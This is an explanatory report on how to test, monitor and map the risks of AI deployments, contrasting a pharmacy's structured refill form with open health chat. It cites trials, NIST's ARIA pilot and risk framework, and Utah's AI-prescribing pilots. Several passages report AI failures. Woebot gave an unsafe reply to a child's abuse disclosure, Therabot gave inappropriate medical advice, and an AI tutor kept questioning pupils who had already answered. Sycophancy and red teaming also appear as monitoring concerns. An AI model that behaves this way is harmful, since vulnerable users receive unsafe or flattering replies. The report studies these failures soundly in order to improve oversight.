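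Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from the chatbot, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four of the 106 users. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians, and an app with millions of users could not easily provide the same supervision.

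Scripted chatbots can also give unsafe replies. In 2018 a BBC reporter posing as a 12-year-old told Woebot about being forced to have sex. Woebot answered that this showed how much the child cared about connection. A human had written that reply for some other situation, and the software matched it to the wrong message. Prewriting replies lets people approve every sentence in advance, but it doesn't ensure that the software will pick one that fits the user's message.

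Woebot's developer compared the two designs more directly in a trial that randomly assigned 160 adults to a scripted or a generative version for two weeks (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*). Users rated the two similarly, and neither caused serious adverse events. But the generative version had technical safeguards around the model, so it was much more constrained than an open chat. A trial of this size would also probably miss a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

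### Fixed procedures for clinicians

Doctors with free access to a chatbot don't necessarily make better diagnoses. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 US physicians on written cases. Half could use GPT-4 however they liked alongside their usual resources. They scored 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it missed most of its potential benefit.

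The trial by Everett and colleagues used a fixed procedure to test AI as a first and as a second opinion. The clinician and the model assessed the case independently. The model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views, and the clinician made the final decision. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

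The procedure plausibly helped, because it ensured that the model received the whole case and that the clinician saw every disagreement. But some of the improvement may come from the model, since the two trials used different versions of it with different instructions, and neither compared the fixed procedure with free chat directly.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared a fixed procedure for using AI with no AI across 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. A model checked the patient's record automatically at set points in the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, so clinicians didn't have to think of asking it. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Penda had also coached its staff to act on the warnings,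 so the result includes the effect of that coaching.

### The costs of structure

Guidance takes time. In the first exercise of the Tennessee trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, pupils with the AI tutor completed about one fewer question and worked about 1.6 minutes longer on a question. They answered more accurately, so the extra time was probably well spent, but a pharmacy or a helpline slowed by similar guidance might not be able to serve as many people.

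A procedure that helps a confused user can annoy one who already understands. In the UK trial, 44.3% of the tutors' edits to LearnLM's messages adjusted the pace, mostly because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to leave while the model was still asking them to explain it. A human supervisor can end such a conversation early, but an unsupervised AI tutor needs a rule for when to stop.

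Frustrated users may stop using the tool. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach rather than give answers, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Nearly all pupils tried it, but the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Maths results improved by about as much as they do with the same practice platform without AI. The trial had no version that gave answers, so it can't show how much of the low use was due to the coaching style.

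Others try to get around the rules. In Chen and colleagues' maths course, some students kept pressing the chatbot for solutions. It withheld them in all 80 sessions the researchers checked, but students could use other AI tools outside exams.

People don't always abandon a restricted tool when a less restricted one is available. *Tracking the Evolution of Student Interactions With an LLM-Powered Tutor* followed an introductory data science class whose AI tutor never revealed solutions. Most of the class used it even though ChatGPT was freely available, and students found it nearly as helpful as human teaching assistants. They may also have used ChatGPT, which the tutor's logs could not record.

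The Turkish trial avoided this problem because staff made sure students used only the assigned program. At home, a student who gets a hint from GPT Tutor can paste the same problem into an ordinary chatbot. The exam result for GPT Tutor therefore measures the effect of its rules when students have no alternative, and the benefit could be smaller in ordinary use.

A pharmacy faces the same problem. If its refill page has no place to ask about a side effect, a patient may ask a general chatbot instead. The page's error rate will stay low, but the chatbot may give the patient a wrong answer, and the pharmacist won't know that the patient asked.

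## How to test and monitor each kind of interaction

An operator can test the pharmacy's refill page by replaying last month's requests, because nothing the model writes changes what those patients entered. Replaying last month's conversations from the health page is less useful. If a new model asks a patient when her headache started and the old model didn't, the transcript has no answer, because her next recorded message is a reply to the old model.

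### Static and interactive tests

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, distinguish two kinds of test by where the next input comes from. A static test is a fixed list of pairs:

D = {(h₁, y₁), (h₂, y₂), …, (h_N, y_N)}

Each h is a history, meaning everything the model reads before it replies, and each y is a target, such as the correct dose. The tester gives the model h and compares its reply r with y. In an interactive test, the next input q depends on the reply:

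next q ~ P(q | h, r)

Here P gives the probability of each possible next message. The tester can't fix a target for every reply in advance, so the score covers the whole conversation. If u is the value of one turn, such as a correct answer or a step towards one, the score is:

J = average of (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T) over many conversations

A clarifying question may be worth nothing by itself but still raise the total, because the patient's answer reveals the symptom that matters.

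A test with several messages is still static if the later prompts stay the same whatever the model replies. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) excludes scripted dialogues from its definition of interactive tests for this reason. MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark of 80 two-turn dialogues, is largely static. A short task with a single tool call can be interactive if the result changes what the model has to deal with next.

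Static tests suit deployments that call the model once per task in a fresh context, such as the refill note, the summary button or a résumé score. They are cheap and repeatable, and let an operator compare two models on identical cases. Xuan and colleagues therefore want interactive tests to supplement static ones rather than turn every evaluation into an expensive simulation.

Open chats, companion apps and tutors need interactive tests because their quality depends partly on what they prompt the person to say. Agents need them too, preferably in a copy of the software they will act on, because one action, such as deleting a file, can change every later step. Even the refill page needs an interactive test. A fixed list of requests can show how often its notes are wrong, but the operator has to show pharmacists the notes to learn how often they catch the errors.

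### Listed cases and simulated users

Testing with listed cases is the least realistic method and usually the cheapest. It can find known faults and show whether an update has brought one back, but it can't reveal a problem nobody thought to list. Running each of the refill form's 1,024 paths 100 times takes 102,400 calls, which would cost about $1,000 at an assumed price of one cent per call.

Writing the targets can cost more than running the tests, especially for free text, where many different replies are acceptable. Testers often have a second model judge the replies instead. In the study that introduced MT-Bench, model judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time. After a pilot in Singapore that tested real generative AI applications, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) concluded that model judges are necessary but need careful design and calibration by humans.

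An automated judge may also miss whether a correct reply helps the user. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (Ding and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a beginner whose program plays no sound and who doesn't understand the first explanation. One assistant repeats that variable names must be consistent, while another tells her to find the line where she created the sound and compare the two names. Ding and Tan argue that an automated judge may score these replies alike because both are correct, but they did not measure how often this happens.

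Simulated users make large-scale interactive tests possible. In the sharded simulation, they revealed a weakness that single-message tests had missed, and they can also show how a model behaves after fifty turns. But they predict real people's behavior poorly. In the UK medical study, results from simulated patients failed to predict how real users would fare.

Long simulations cost far more than single questions because the software resends the conversation history at every turn. If each turn adds 200 tokens, the model processes 200 tokens in a one-turn test and a total of 42,000 in a 20-turn conversation. The simulated user and the judge add to the cost. Still, a developer can run thousands of conversations overnight without recruiting anyone.

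### Expert probing

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. They can change their approach after each reply, which a fixed list of test cases can't do, so they are good at finding rare and serious failures. Red teaming takes skilled people days and sometimes requires special access to the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low. Results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attacks they try and which tools the model can use. Researchers have also questioned whether red-teaming results are reproducible.

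Small red-teaming exercises are common. NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) describes how five of the research organisation's staff tested a health assistant for caregivers of older adults before any study participants used it. Five people can find obvious faults with little effort, but they can try only a small part of what caregivers might ask.

A more skilled red team finds more failures but is less like ordinary users. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise at a cybersecurity conference in October 2024 for which the organisers picked red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier NIST pilot. If such a team makes a patient-facing chatbot fail, the operator learns that the failure is possible, but not how many patients will encounter it.

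### Trials with real users and the ARIA pilot

Trials with real users can show whether people mention the right facts, understand the reply and act on it. Adding a control group can also show whether people do better with the product than without it. These trials are slow and expensive, and participants usually know they are in a study.

NIST combined three of these methods in a pilot of ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning travel (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

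Each task stands in for a more dangerous one. Spoilers represent private or hazardous information that a model should withhold, dietary needs represent harms from personalisation, such as bias, and false travel information represents confabulation. This let NIST use human testers without exposing them to much harm. However, an application that keeps the end of a TV series secret may not protect a medical record as well.

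NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, an engineer typically ran scripted prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application reveal what it should withhold, or withhold what it should provide. In field testing, people pursued an ordinary goal, such as planning a trip, and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed. Red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires, and seven annotators judged 508 dialogues.

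*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analyses three of the applications using 196 annotated sessions and the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
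| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The applications did different tasks, so they can't be ranked by score, but the differences within each row are informative. The meal planner did badly on the script and fairly well with field testers. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the model performed poorly on automated single-turn prompts, or the script didn't reflect how people plan meals.

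The first reason explains little of the gap. Annotators also judged the field sessions, answering five of the same questions at both levels. Their scores on those five questions averaged 6.3 for the script and 2.8 for the field sessions, so they too found fewer problems in the field.

The script (NIST, 2025) seems to be part of the explanation. It requests hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy and for someone with coeliac disease, and at one point requests them as raw as possible. The last prompt complains that the recipe has no cheese, and because the script is fixed, it includes this complaint even if the recipe has cheese. Rare needs still belong in a test, because 19 field testers may not include anyone with coeliac disease. The model-testing scores are also based on small samples.

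The TV guide did better on the script than in the field. Its users found it unhelpful and incomplete and rated it 5.00, worse than the annotators' 3.58 for field sessions (higher scores are worse). Scripted testing alone would have missed this, and field testing alone would have missed most of the meal planner's problems. NIST uses the highest score from the three levels as the overall score, so a good result at one level can't offset a bad one at another.

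Judging the transcripts was also difficult. In 111 of the 741 cases they considered (15%), annotators couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules. NIST also had to supply the scripts, testing software, recruitment and annotation. Its plans for the full programme include several thousand field testers over multiple sessions, with some in control groups. Few companies could afford that for one chatbot.

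NIST has since turned to helping organisations plan their own tests. UMBC (2026) announced in August that NIST wanted comments on a four-stage framework for tailoring tests to a particular system, and in September NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

### What a clean record proves

Even a perfect test result leaves room for failures. Suppose a system fails in each case with probability p, and a tester runs n independent cases. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

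(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases.

Small failure rates add up over a long conversation. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 turns is:

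1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

Passing a test of single replies is weak evidence that a model will get through a long chat without failing. A model that gave 500 clean replies in testing could still fail in 0.6% of replies. At that rate, about 45% of 100-turn conversations would contain a failure, since 1 − 0.994^100 is roughly 0.45.

The first sum assumes that the test cases resemble real use, and both sums assume that one failure doesn't affect the chance of another. For a form, an operator can draw test cases at random from real requests, and each call starts with a fresh context. For a chat, the tester has to guess what users will write, and users' later messages depend on the replies they get.

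A bad reply stays in the conversation's context and can cause more bad replies. If 0.1% of replies are bad, a conversation with 100 replies contains 0.1 bad ones on average. If failures are independent, 9.5% of these conversations will have at least one. If failures cluster so that each affected conversation has ten, only 1% of conversations will be affected, but the users in them will be worse off. If the failure rate rises as a conversation goes on, testing only opening messages will underestimate it.

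Treating each conversation as one test case avoids part of this problem. A tester then needs 3,000 conversations without a failure to show that fewer than 0.1% of conversations fail, however the failures cluster within them. At 100 turns each, that means 300,000 replies, and the simulated or recruited users still have to behave like real ones.

Forms don't fully meet the assumptions either. In the earlier example, 150 of 10,000 letters prescribe a weekly dose, and the faulty menu mishandles all of them. A random sample of 100 letters has a 22% chance of containing none of these, because 0.985^100 is about 0.22. In that case the operator would see no errors from the menu, even though every weekly prescription fails. Testing each known type of prescription separately guards against this.

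### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah is building such a record with real patients. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI can issue initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments for one year. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AI picks from a short list and that a physician's oversight loosens in three stages. The last column below gives the result of the first sum, assuming the physician finds no wrong prescriptions.

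| Patients | What the physician does | Upper bound at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription first | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

When the second stage begins, the evidence is still consistent with a 3% failure rate, which would mean 12 wrong prescriptions among the next 400 patients. The physician might find all 12, but only after the AI had issued them. That may be acceptable for skin creams, since the short list limits the harm a wrong choice can do, but it would be much harder to justify for blood thinners.

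These bounds cover only errors that the physician notices. If she notices 60% of them, the true upper bounds are 5% and 1%. A patient might also leave out a relevant fact, and a physician who reads only the same file as the AI cannot tell. The first patients may also differ from later ones, for example by being younger or more comfortable with technology.

The weekly sample has to catch changes, such as a faulty update. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the failure rate to 1%. The chance of seeing no error in a given week is 0.99^20, or 82%, so the physician would take more than five weeks on average to find the first error. Checking more prescriptions right after each update would shorten the delay.

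Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, has longer stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after both. But the AI can renew nearly 200 medicines, so 1,250 patients average about six per medicine, far too few to rule out a fault that affects only one medicine.

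The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring. The company may not exclude liability for harm in its terms of service or present the pilot as a state endorsement. The agreement also provides for outside auditors, vetted by the state, who can check the results using de-identified patient data. Outside audits are important because a company monitoring itself has an incentive to find few failures.

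### Gaps in monitoring after release

Monitoring is the most realistic method because it covers real users with real problems. It can also catch changes that earlier tests could not, such as a new kind of user or a model update. However, it finds many failures only after they have affected someone, and its costs continue as long as the product runs.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) collects monitoring problems from 87 papers and three workshops. The workshops included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has.

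Of the 19 challenges specific to one category, six are about how people interact with a system, which NIST calls human factors. No other category has as many. Human factors also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected it. Counts of comments don't measure how serious a problem is, but the gaps match the harms that are hardest to see in open chat.

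Operators often don't know who is using a system, for example children or doctors, or what those users want from it. Workshop participants also asked how to record changes in people's behaviour after they use a system, and how to monitor sycophancy. One said people in the field think too little about the feedback loop between people and AI systems.

User feedback only partly fills these gaps. One workshop participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. In open chat, such surveys would miss people who rate potentially harmful conversations highly, as many did in Sharma and colleagues' study.

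Monitoring also requires a way to check whether an output was right. According to the report, correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable after release. The pharmacy can compare a refill note with the doctor's letter the same day, but it may never learn whether a patient who got advice about a headache saw a doctor. Researchers could find out through field studies, though one participant said that organisations can take months to approve even studies exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

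NIST (2026) lists as open questions how often to monitor, whether the level of risk should determine the frequency, and how to balance automated and human checks.

### Counting errors and reading conversations

A workflow's operator can learn a lot from counts and timings. The software can record how often the pharmacist changes a dose, how often the model chooses "none of these" and how long each review takes. These records also involve health data, but the pharmacist already needs to see the prescription to do her job, and a manager can follow the totals without opening any patient's file.

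The number of corrections alone is a poor measure of how many errors occur, because it also falls when reviewers stop paying attention. The operator can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting errors in invented records and having software remove those records before they reach the dispensing system. If pharmacists catch 30 of 50 planted errors, they catch about 60%, so 120 real corrections suggest about 200 real errors. The estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

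An open chat has no equivalent count, because a patient may say thank you after a bad answer as well as a good one, so a person or a program has to read the conversation. If a check takes two minutes for a refill note and ten for a conversation, checking 3,000 of each takes 100 hours for the notes and 500 for the conversations. Having a person read the conversations also exposes 3,000 people's worries to a stranger, possibly including details about relatives who never used the product.

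Monitoring conflicts more with privacy when harms build up over weeks. To notice that a patient asks about the same headache every evening, the monitor has to link her conversations, which reveals much more about her than any one of them. Removing her name may not be enough to protect her privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of what someone did can help others identify them.

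Automated screening reduces the number of conversations that people read. Anthropic's Clio, for example, reports patterns across many conversations. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and acknowledge that the tool can't establish what a user intended. Screening limits who sees conversations but doesn't make them private, because a model still processes every one.

Storing no conversations, as at Argonne, protects privacy most but leaves nothing to review. For a health chat, a reasonable compromise is to screen automatically for signs of danger and have trained staff read the flagged conversations, plus a small random sample from users who have agreed to it. Staff need the random sample to find what the screen misses. But users with the most sensitive conversations may be less likely to agree, so the sample may underrepresent those conversations.

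## How to map the risks of a deployment by its form of interaction

An operator needs to work out what could go wrong, and for whom, before choosing between a scripted test and a trial with patients. Risk mapping records a system's purpose, users, setting and possible harms before anyone measures those harms. It is one of the main functions in the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023 for voluntary use.

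### NIST's map function

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (establish the context), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). The map function has 18 subcategories in five groups, which cover the context of use, the type of system, its expected benefits and costs, its components, and its effects on people. An organisation that has worked through them should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. NIST expects it to keep mapping after launch, as the context and the system's capabilities change.

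NIST's 2024 Generative AI Profile adds 39 suggested actions to the map function. The table lists the four that relate most directly to the form of interaction. The pharmacy examples are invented.

| Action | What NIST suggests | Example on the refill page | Example in the health chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP-1.1-003 | Plan how to measure the identified risks, taking in anticipated human-AI configurations, foreseeable misuse and "off-label use" | A pharmacist approves notes unread | A patient uses the chat for company |
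| MP-3.4-005 | Keep tracking the outcomes of human-AI configurations | The share of planted errors that pharmacists catch | Whether patients with urgent symptoms sought care |
| MP-3.4-006 | Involve users and staff in prototyping and testing, including crisis situations | Pharmacists try the page with a long backlog | Patients and nurses try it with messages about an overdose |
| MP-4.1-008 | Re-evaluate risks when a model moves to a new domain, and set up warnings for such moves | The chain adds veterinary medicines | Patients start asking about debt or divorce |

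An operator normally knows when a form enters a new domain, because the operator made the change. In an open chat, users can change the domain on their own, as Claude's users do when they turn from slide decks to medical questions at the weekend. The warnings in MP-4.1-008 therefore matter much more for chat. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses, but MP-4.1-008 isn't among the ten of the 39 actions tagged "human-AI configuration", so an operator who filters by that tag will miss it.

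The Profile also offers actions for only nine of the 18 map subcategories. The nine it skips include the scope of the application and the process for human oversight, two of the main differences between a form and an open chat. NIST says its working group concentrated on governance, content provenance (records of where content came from), testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. The 2023 framework still covers oversight, but only in one sentence about defining, assessing and documenting the process, so a pharmacy has to work out for itself how many notes one person can check in an hour.

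NIST comes closest to ranking risks by form of interaction in its remark about confabulation and open-ended prompts, but none of the 39 map actions is tagged for confabulation. In the Profile's governance section, NIST suggests acceptable-use policies for different configurations, naming chatbots and decision-making tasks, with criteria for the queries a system should refuse. It also lets organisations exempt generative AI embedded in other software from their inventory of AI systems. The refill page could easily be exempted because it doesn't look like an AI product, and then nobody would map its risks.

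The organisation decides the rest, including how much risk to accept, which actions to use and what counts as one system. NIST says that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist".

The framework may soon change. NIST's project home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes version 1.0 as under revision and does not support some vendors' claims that version 2.0 is already out. According to a note that now opens NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The four actions in the table concern none of these subjects, so they will probably remain in some form. The subcategory on the demographic diversity of the mapping team is more likely to be removed.

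### Impact assessments and bank examinations

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing the impact of an AI system. It covers much of the same ground as NIST's map function but starts from the people and groups the system may affect. The assessor describes the intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then the benefits and harms for each group. The standard also covers the assessment process in more detail than the map function does, including when to do an assessment, who approves it and which sensitive uses need closer scrutiny.

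That would help a pharmacy consider people who never use the product, such as a sister whose quarrels a patient describes in the chat. It wouldn't necessarily lead the pharmacy to assess the form and the chat separately. Each assessment under the standard covers an AI system, and a pharmacy chain that treats its model and everything attached to it as one system could write a single assessment for both.

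Banks in the United States also have to satisfy outside examiners. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has written a framework for examiners to evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence". Its first component is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use", followed by risk classification and by controls that keep a person "in the loop" (approving actions) or "on the loop" (watching and able to step in). The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting agents into risk tiers.

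Starting from permitted use is easy for the refill page, because one sentence can describe what users may do there. For the health chat, the chain would have to decide whether to permit questions about divorce, and then find out whether anything stronger than the system prompt enforces that decision.

### A procedure in seven steps

When two interactions share a model, the procedure below gives each its own entry in the risk register instead of giving both one overall rating. It combines NIST's actions with the evidence on how forms and chats fail.

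1. **Split the product into separate interactions.** A new one begins wherever a different person enters something or the output goes to a different reader. On the refill page, the patient filling in the form and the pharmacist reading the note are two interactions, and the second is easy to forget.

2. **Record each interaction on the dimensions of structure.** The six dimensions run from what goes into the model, including documents and stored notes, to who sees the output before it has effect.

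3. **List the failures that the form of interaction invites.** Menus can lack the right option, and reviewers can stop reading. In an open chat, people leave out facts and misread advice, replies can drift, and some users come to depend on the model. Invented users help here. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a benchmark for open-ended conversation built around a typical user, a malicious user without special skills and a user at risk of self-harm, and they adopt the same approach for finance.

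4. **Choose the unit of exposure.** This is the thing the operator counts when estimating how often harm occurs. For a workflow it is normally one case. For a conversation it should be one user over a period such as a year, with single conversations as a second unit for sudden dangers.

5. **Estimate likelihood and severity separately.** Mark every number as measured, taken from a study or guessed. Where no number is possible, write down why, as NIST recommends for risks that an organisation can't measure.

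6. **Name a test and an owner.** The test should replace the guess that matters most to the result. The owner should be one person with the authority to switch the interaction off. Gehrmann and colleagues warn that complex systems can produce "organized irresponsibility", in which each part has someone in charge and the whole has nobody.

7. **Define what triggers a new mapping.** Typical triggers are a new model version, a memory feature, a new group of users or a sharp change in the monitoring figures. If a supplier runs the software, the contract should oblige it to announce changes.

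The unit of exposure needs the most thought because it determines which harms the map can show. NIST notes that the risks of generative AI can materialise abruptly or over long periods. Suppose two chat services each have 30,000 conversations a month, one from 30,000 people who each visit once and the other from 1,000 people who visit every day. Counting conversations gives both services the same exposure, although only the second has daily users who might be replacing their friends or their doctor with a chatbot.

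The opposite mistake is possible with a workflow. If a pharmacy chain counts patients instead of refills, a patient on eight medicines counts the same as a patient on one, despite having eight times as many chances of a wrong note.

### The pharmacy's refill form and open chat

The table applies the procedure to the pharmacy chain, which runs both services on the same model. All the numbers are invented, and a real operator would have to replace those in the rows marked "assumed" with its own data.

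| | Refill form | Open health chat |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient enters | Choices from menus | Anything |
| Who chooses the next step | Code | The patient and the model |
| Output | A short note in a fixed format | Free text of any length |
| Length and memory | One call in a fresh context | Any length, with the history kept for a year |
| Purpose | Renewing a prescription | Health questions, in practice anything |
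| Who sees the output first | A pharmacist | The patient alone |
| Main failures | Wrong dose; no place to mention a new medicine; notes approved unread | Missing symptoms; misread advice; growing agreement with the patient; dependence |
| Unit of exposure | One refill | One patient over a year, and one conversation for emergencies |
| Volume (assumed) | 100,000 refills a month | 100,000 conversations a month with 40,000 patients, 800 of whom come daily |
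| Likelihood (assumed) | 1 note in 1,000 is wrong, and pharmacists catch 90% of those | 1 conversation in 200 concerns an emergency, and 20% of those patients don't seek urgent care; 5% of daily users put off a needed doctor's visit within a year |
| Expected failures | 10 wrong notes a month get through | 100 missed emergencies a month; 40 daily users a year who put off care |
| Worst plausible outcome | A fatal dose | A death from an untreated emergency, or a suicide |
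| Test | Every path, run repeatedly; planted errors for the pharmacists | A trial with patients; long simulated conversations; crisis scenarios |
| Owner | Head of dispensing | Clinical director |
| Triggers for a new mapping | New model, menu or type of medicine; a sudden fall in corrections | New model or memory feature; new subjects; more than 1,000 daily users |

Multiplying the assumptions gives the expected failures. The form produces 100 wrong notes a month, as in the earlier example. For the chat, 1 in 200 of 100,000 conversations is an emergency, which makes 500 emergencies, and the chat goes wrong in 20% of them, or 100. Both services therefore go wrong 100 times a month, or once per 1,000 uses, but pharmacists stop 90 of the form's errors before they reach anyone and miss the other 10.

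The calculation also shows that the first guess to check is how often conversations concern an emergency. If the rate were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 200, the chat would miss only 10 emergencies a month. Before launch, a chain might have no idea which figure is closer. It could classify a few thousand questions that patients have already asked its staff by phone or email, then do the same with real conversations after a small launch.

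The daily users are only 2% of the patients, but at 30 conversations each they account for 24% of all conversations. A random sample would include many of their conversations, but each could look harmless on its own. The map therefore needs a row for patients over a year, even though 40 people who put off care seem few next to 1,200 missed emergencies in the same period.

NIST points out that harm presumes a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the system, so these counts do not yet measure the harm the service causes. Suppose that without the chat, the same 500 patients would have searched the web or asked a relative, and 15% would have failed to seek urgent care. That would mean 75 missed emergencies, so the chat adds 25. If 25% would have failed to seek care, 125 emergencies would have been missed, and the chat prevents 25. Either result is plausible, because in the UK experiment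 with 1,298 adults, chatbot users and the control group chose the right course of action about equally often. Only a trial with a control group could show whether the chat adds or prevents missed emergencies at this pharmacy.

The form also needs a baseline. If staff used to type the notes by hand and made mistakes in 1 note out of 500, the model has halved the number of errors that reach the pharmacist, but that benefit can disappear if she now catches a smaller share of them.

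Given these figures, a sensible first decision would be to launch the form and hold back the chat until a trial has tested it on urgent symptoms. The chain could also add some structure to the chat with a fixed opening screen that has checkboxes for chest pain, sudden severe headache and thoughts of suicide, and gives a phone number to anyone who ticks one. The screen would be a separate interaction with its own entry in the map. It would still miss patients who develop symptoms during the conversation.

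Closing the refill page would mean patients have to phone, but some of the 800 daily users of the chat may lose something they have come to rely on if it closes. NIST lists emotional entanglement among the factors to consider when taking a system out of service. Before the chat launches, the clinical director therefore needs a plan for shutting it down.

### Adding a comment box to the form

Suppose the chain now adds an optional field, "Anything else we should know?", to the refill form. If one patient in ten uses it, the chain receives 10,000 comments a month. If 1 comment in 200 describes an emergency, that makes 50 emergencies a month. The chain could send the comments straight to the pharmacist or let the model read and answer them. The table shows only the rows that change.

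| Row | Only the pharmacist reads the box | The model answers the box |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient enters | Menu choices and free text | Menu choices and free text |
| Output | No change | The note, plus a free-text reply |
| Who sees the output first | No change | The patient sees the reply before any pharmacist does |
| Main failures | An urgent comment waits in the queue; notes get less attention | A confident wrong answer; a missed emergency; a comment that alters the note |
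| Expected failures (assumed) | 25 urgent comments a month wait overnight | 10 missed emergencies a month |
| Test | Time how quickly staff read urgent comments | A sample of real comments and a trial with patients, as for the chat |
| Owner | No change | The clinical director shares responsibility |
| Triggers for a new mapping | A growing backlog | New subjects in the comments |

The first version keeps the model's task the same but still has risks. If half of the 50 urgent comments arrive after closing time, 25 patients will have reported an emergency when no one is there to read it. Reading 10,000 comments at 30 seconds each also takes about 83 hours a month, which leaves less time for checking doses.

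The second version replies to every patient immediately. If it misses 20% of the emergencies, as the chat does, it misses 10 a month, the same as the number of wrong notes that get through. On these assumptions, it handles emergencies better than a box that nobody reads until morning. But it also answers the other 9,950 comments, including questions about alcohol, pregnancy and doubled doses, and the menu tests provide no evidence about those answers.

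Some rows stay the same in both versions. The menus and the order of the steps don't change, and each request still begins in a fresh context. The unit of exposure remains one refill as long as the patient can't respond to the reply. If the chain later allows follow-up messages, the form will contain a second health chat, and the chain should copy most of the right-hand column from the first table.

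### Laws that depend on the form of interaction

The form of interaction can also determine which laws apply. In the European Union, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms. Providers of chatbots and other systems designed to interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* notes an exception when this is obvious from the circumstances, and adds that the guidelines are not legally binding.

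The duty applies to the product rather than the model inside it. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it therefore covers companies that build on another company's model. A European pharmacy chain that offers a health chat under its own name could legally be the provider, even if it has never trained a model.

AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says a system must meet four conditions to count as interactive, including that its provider intends it to interact with a natural person. The menu-only refill page probably falls outside the duty, since the patient exchanges nothing with the model and the pharmacist only reads a note. The duty would probably apply if the page had a comment box that the model answered.

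Article 50 also requires generated content to be marked in a machine-readable way. This duty depends on what a system produces rather than how people use it, so a structured product can fall outside the disclosure duty and still have to mark its output. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to the law firm William Fry.

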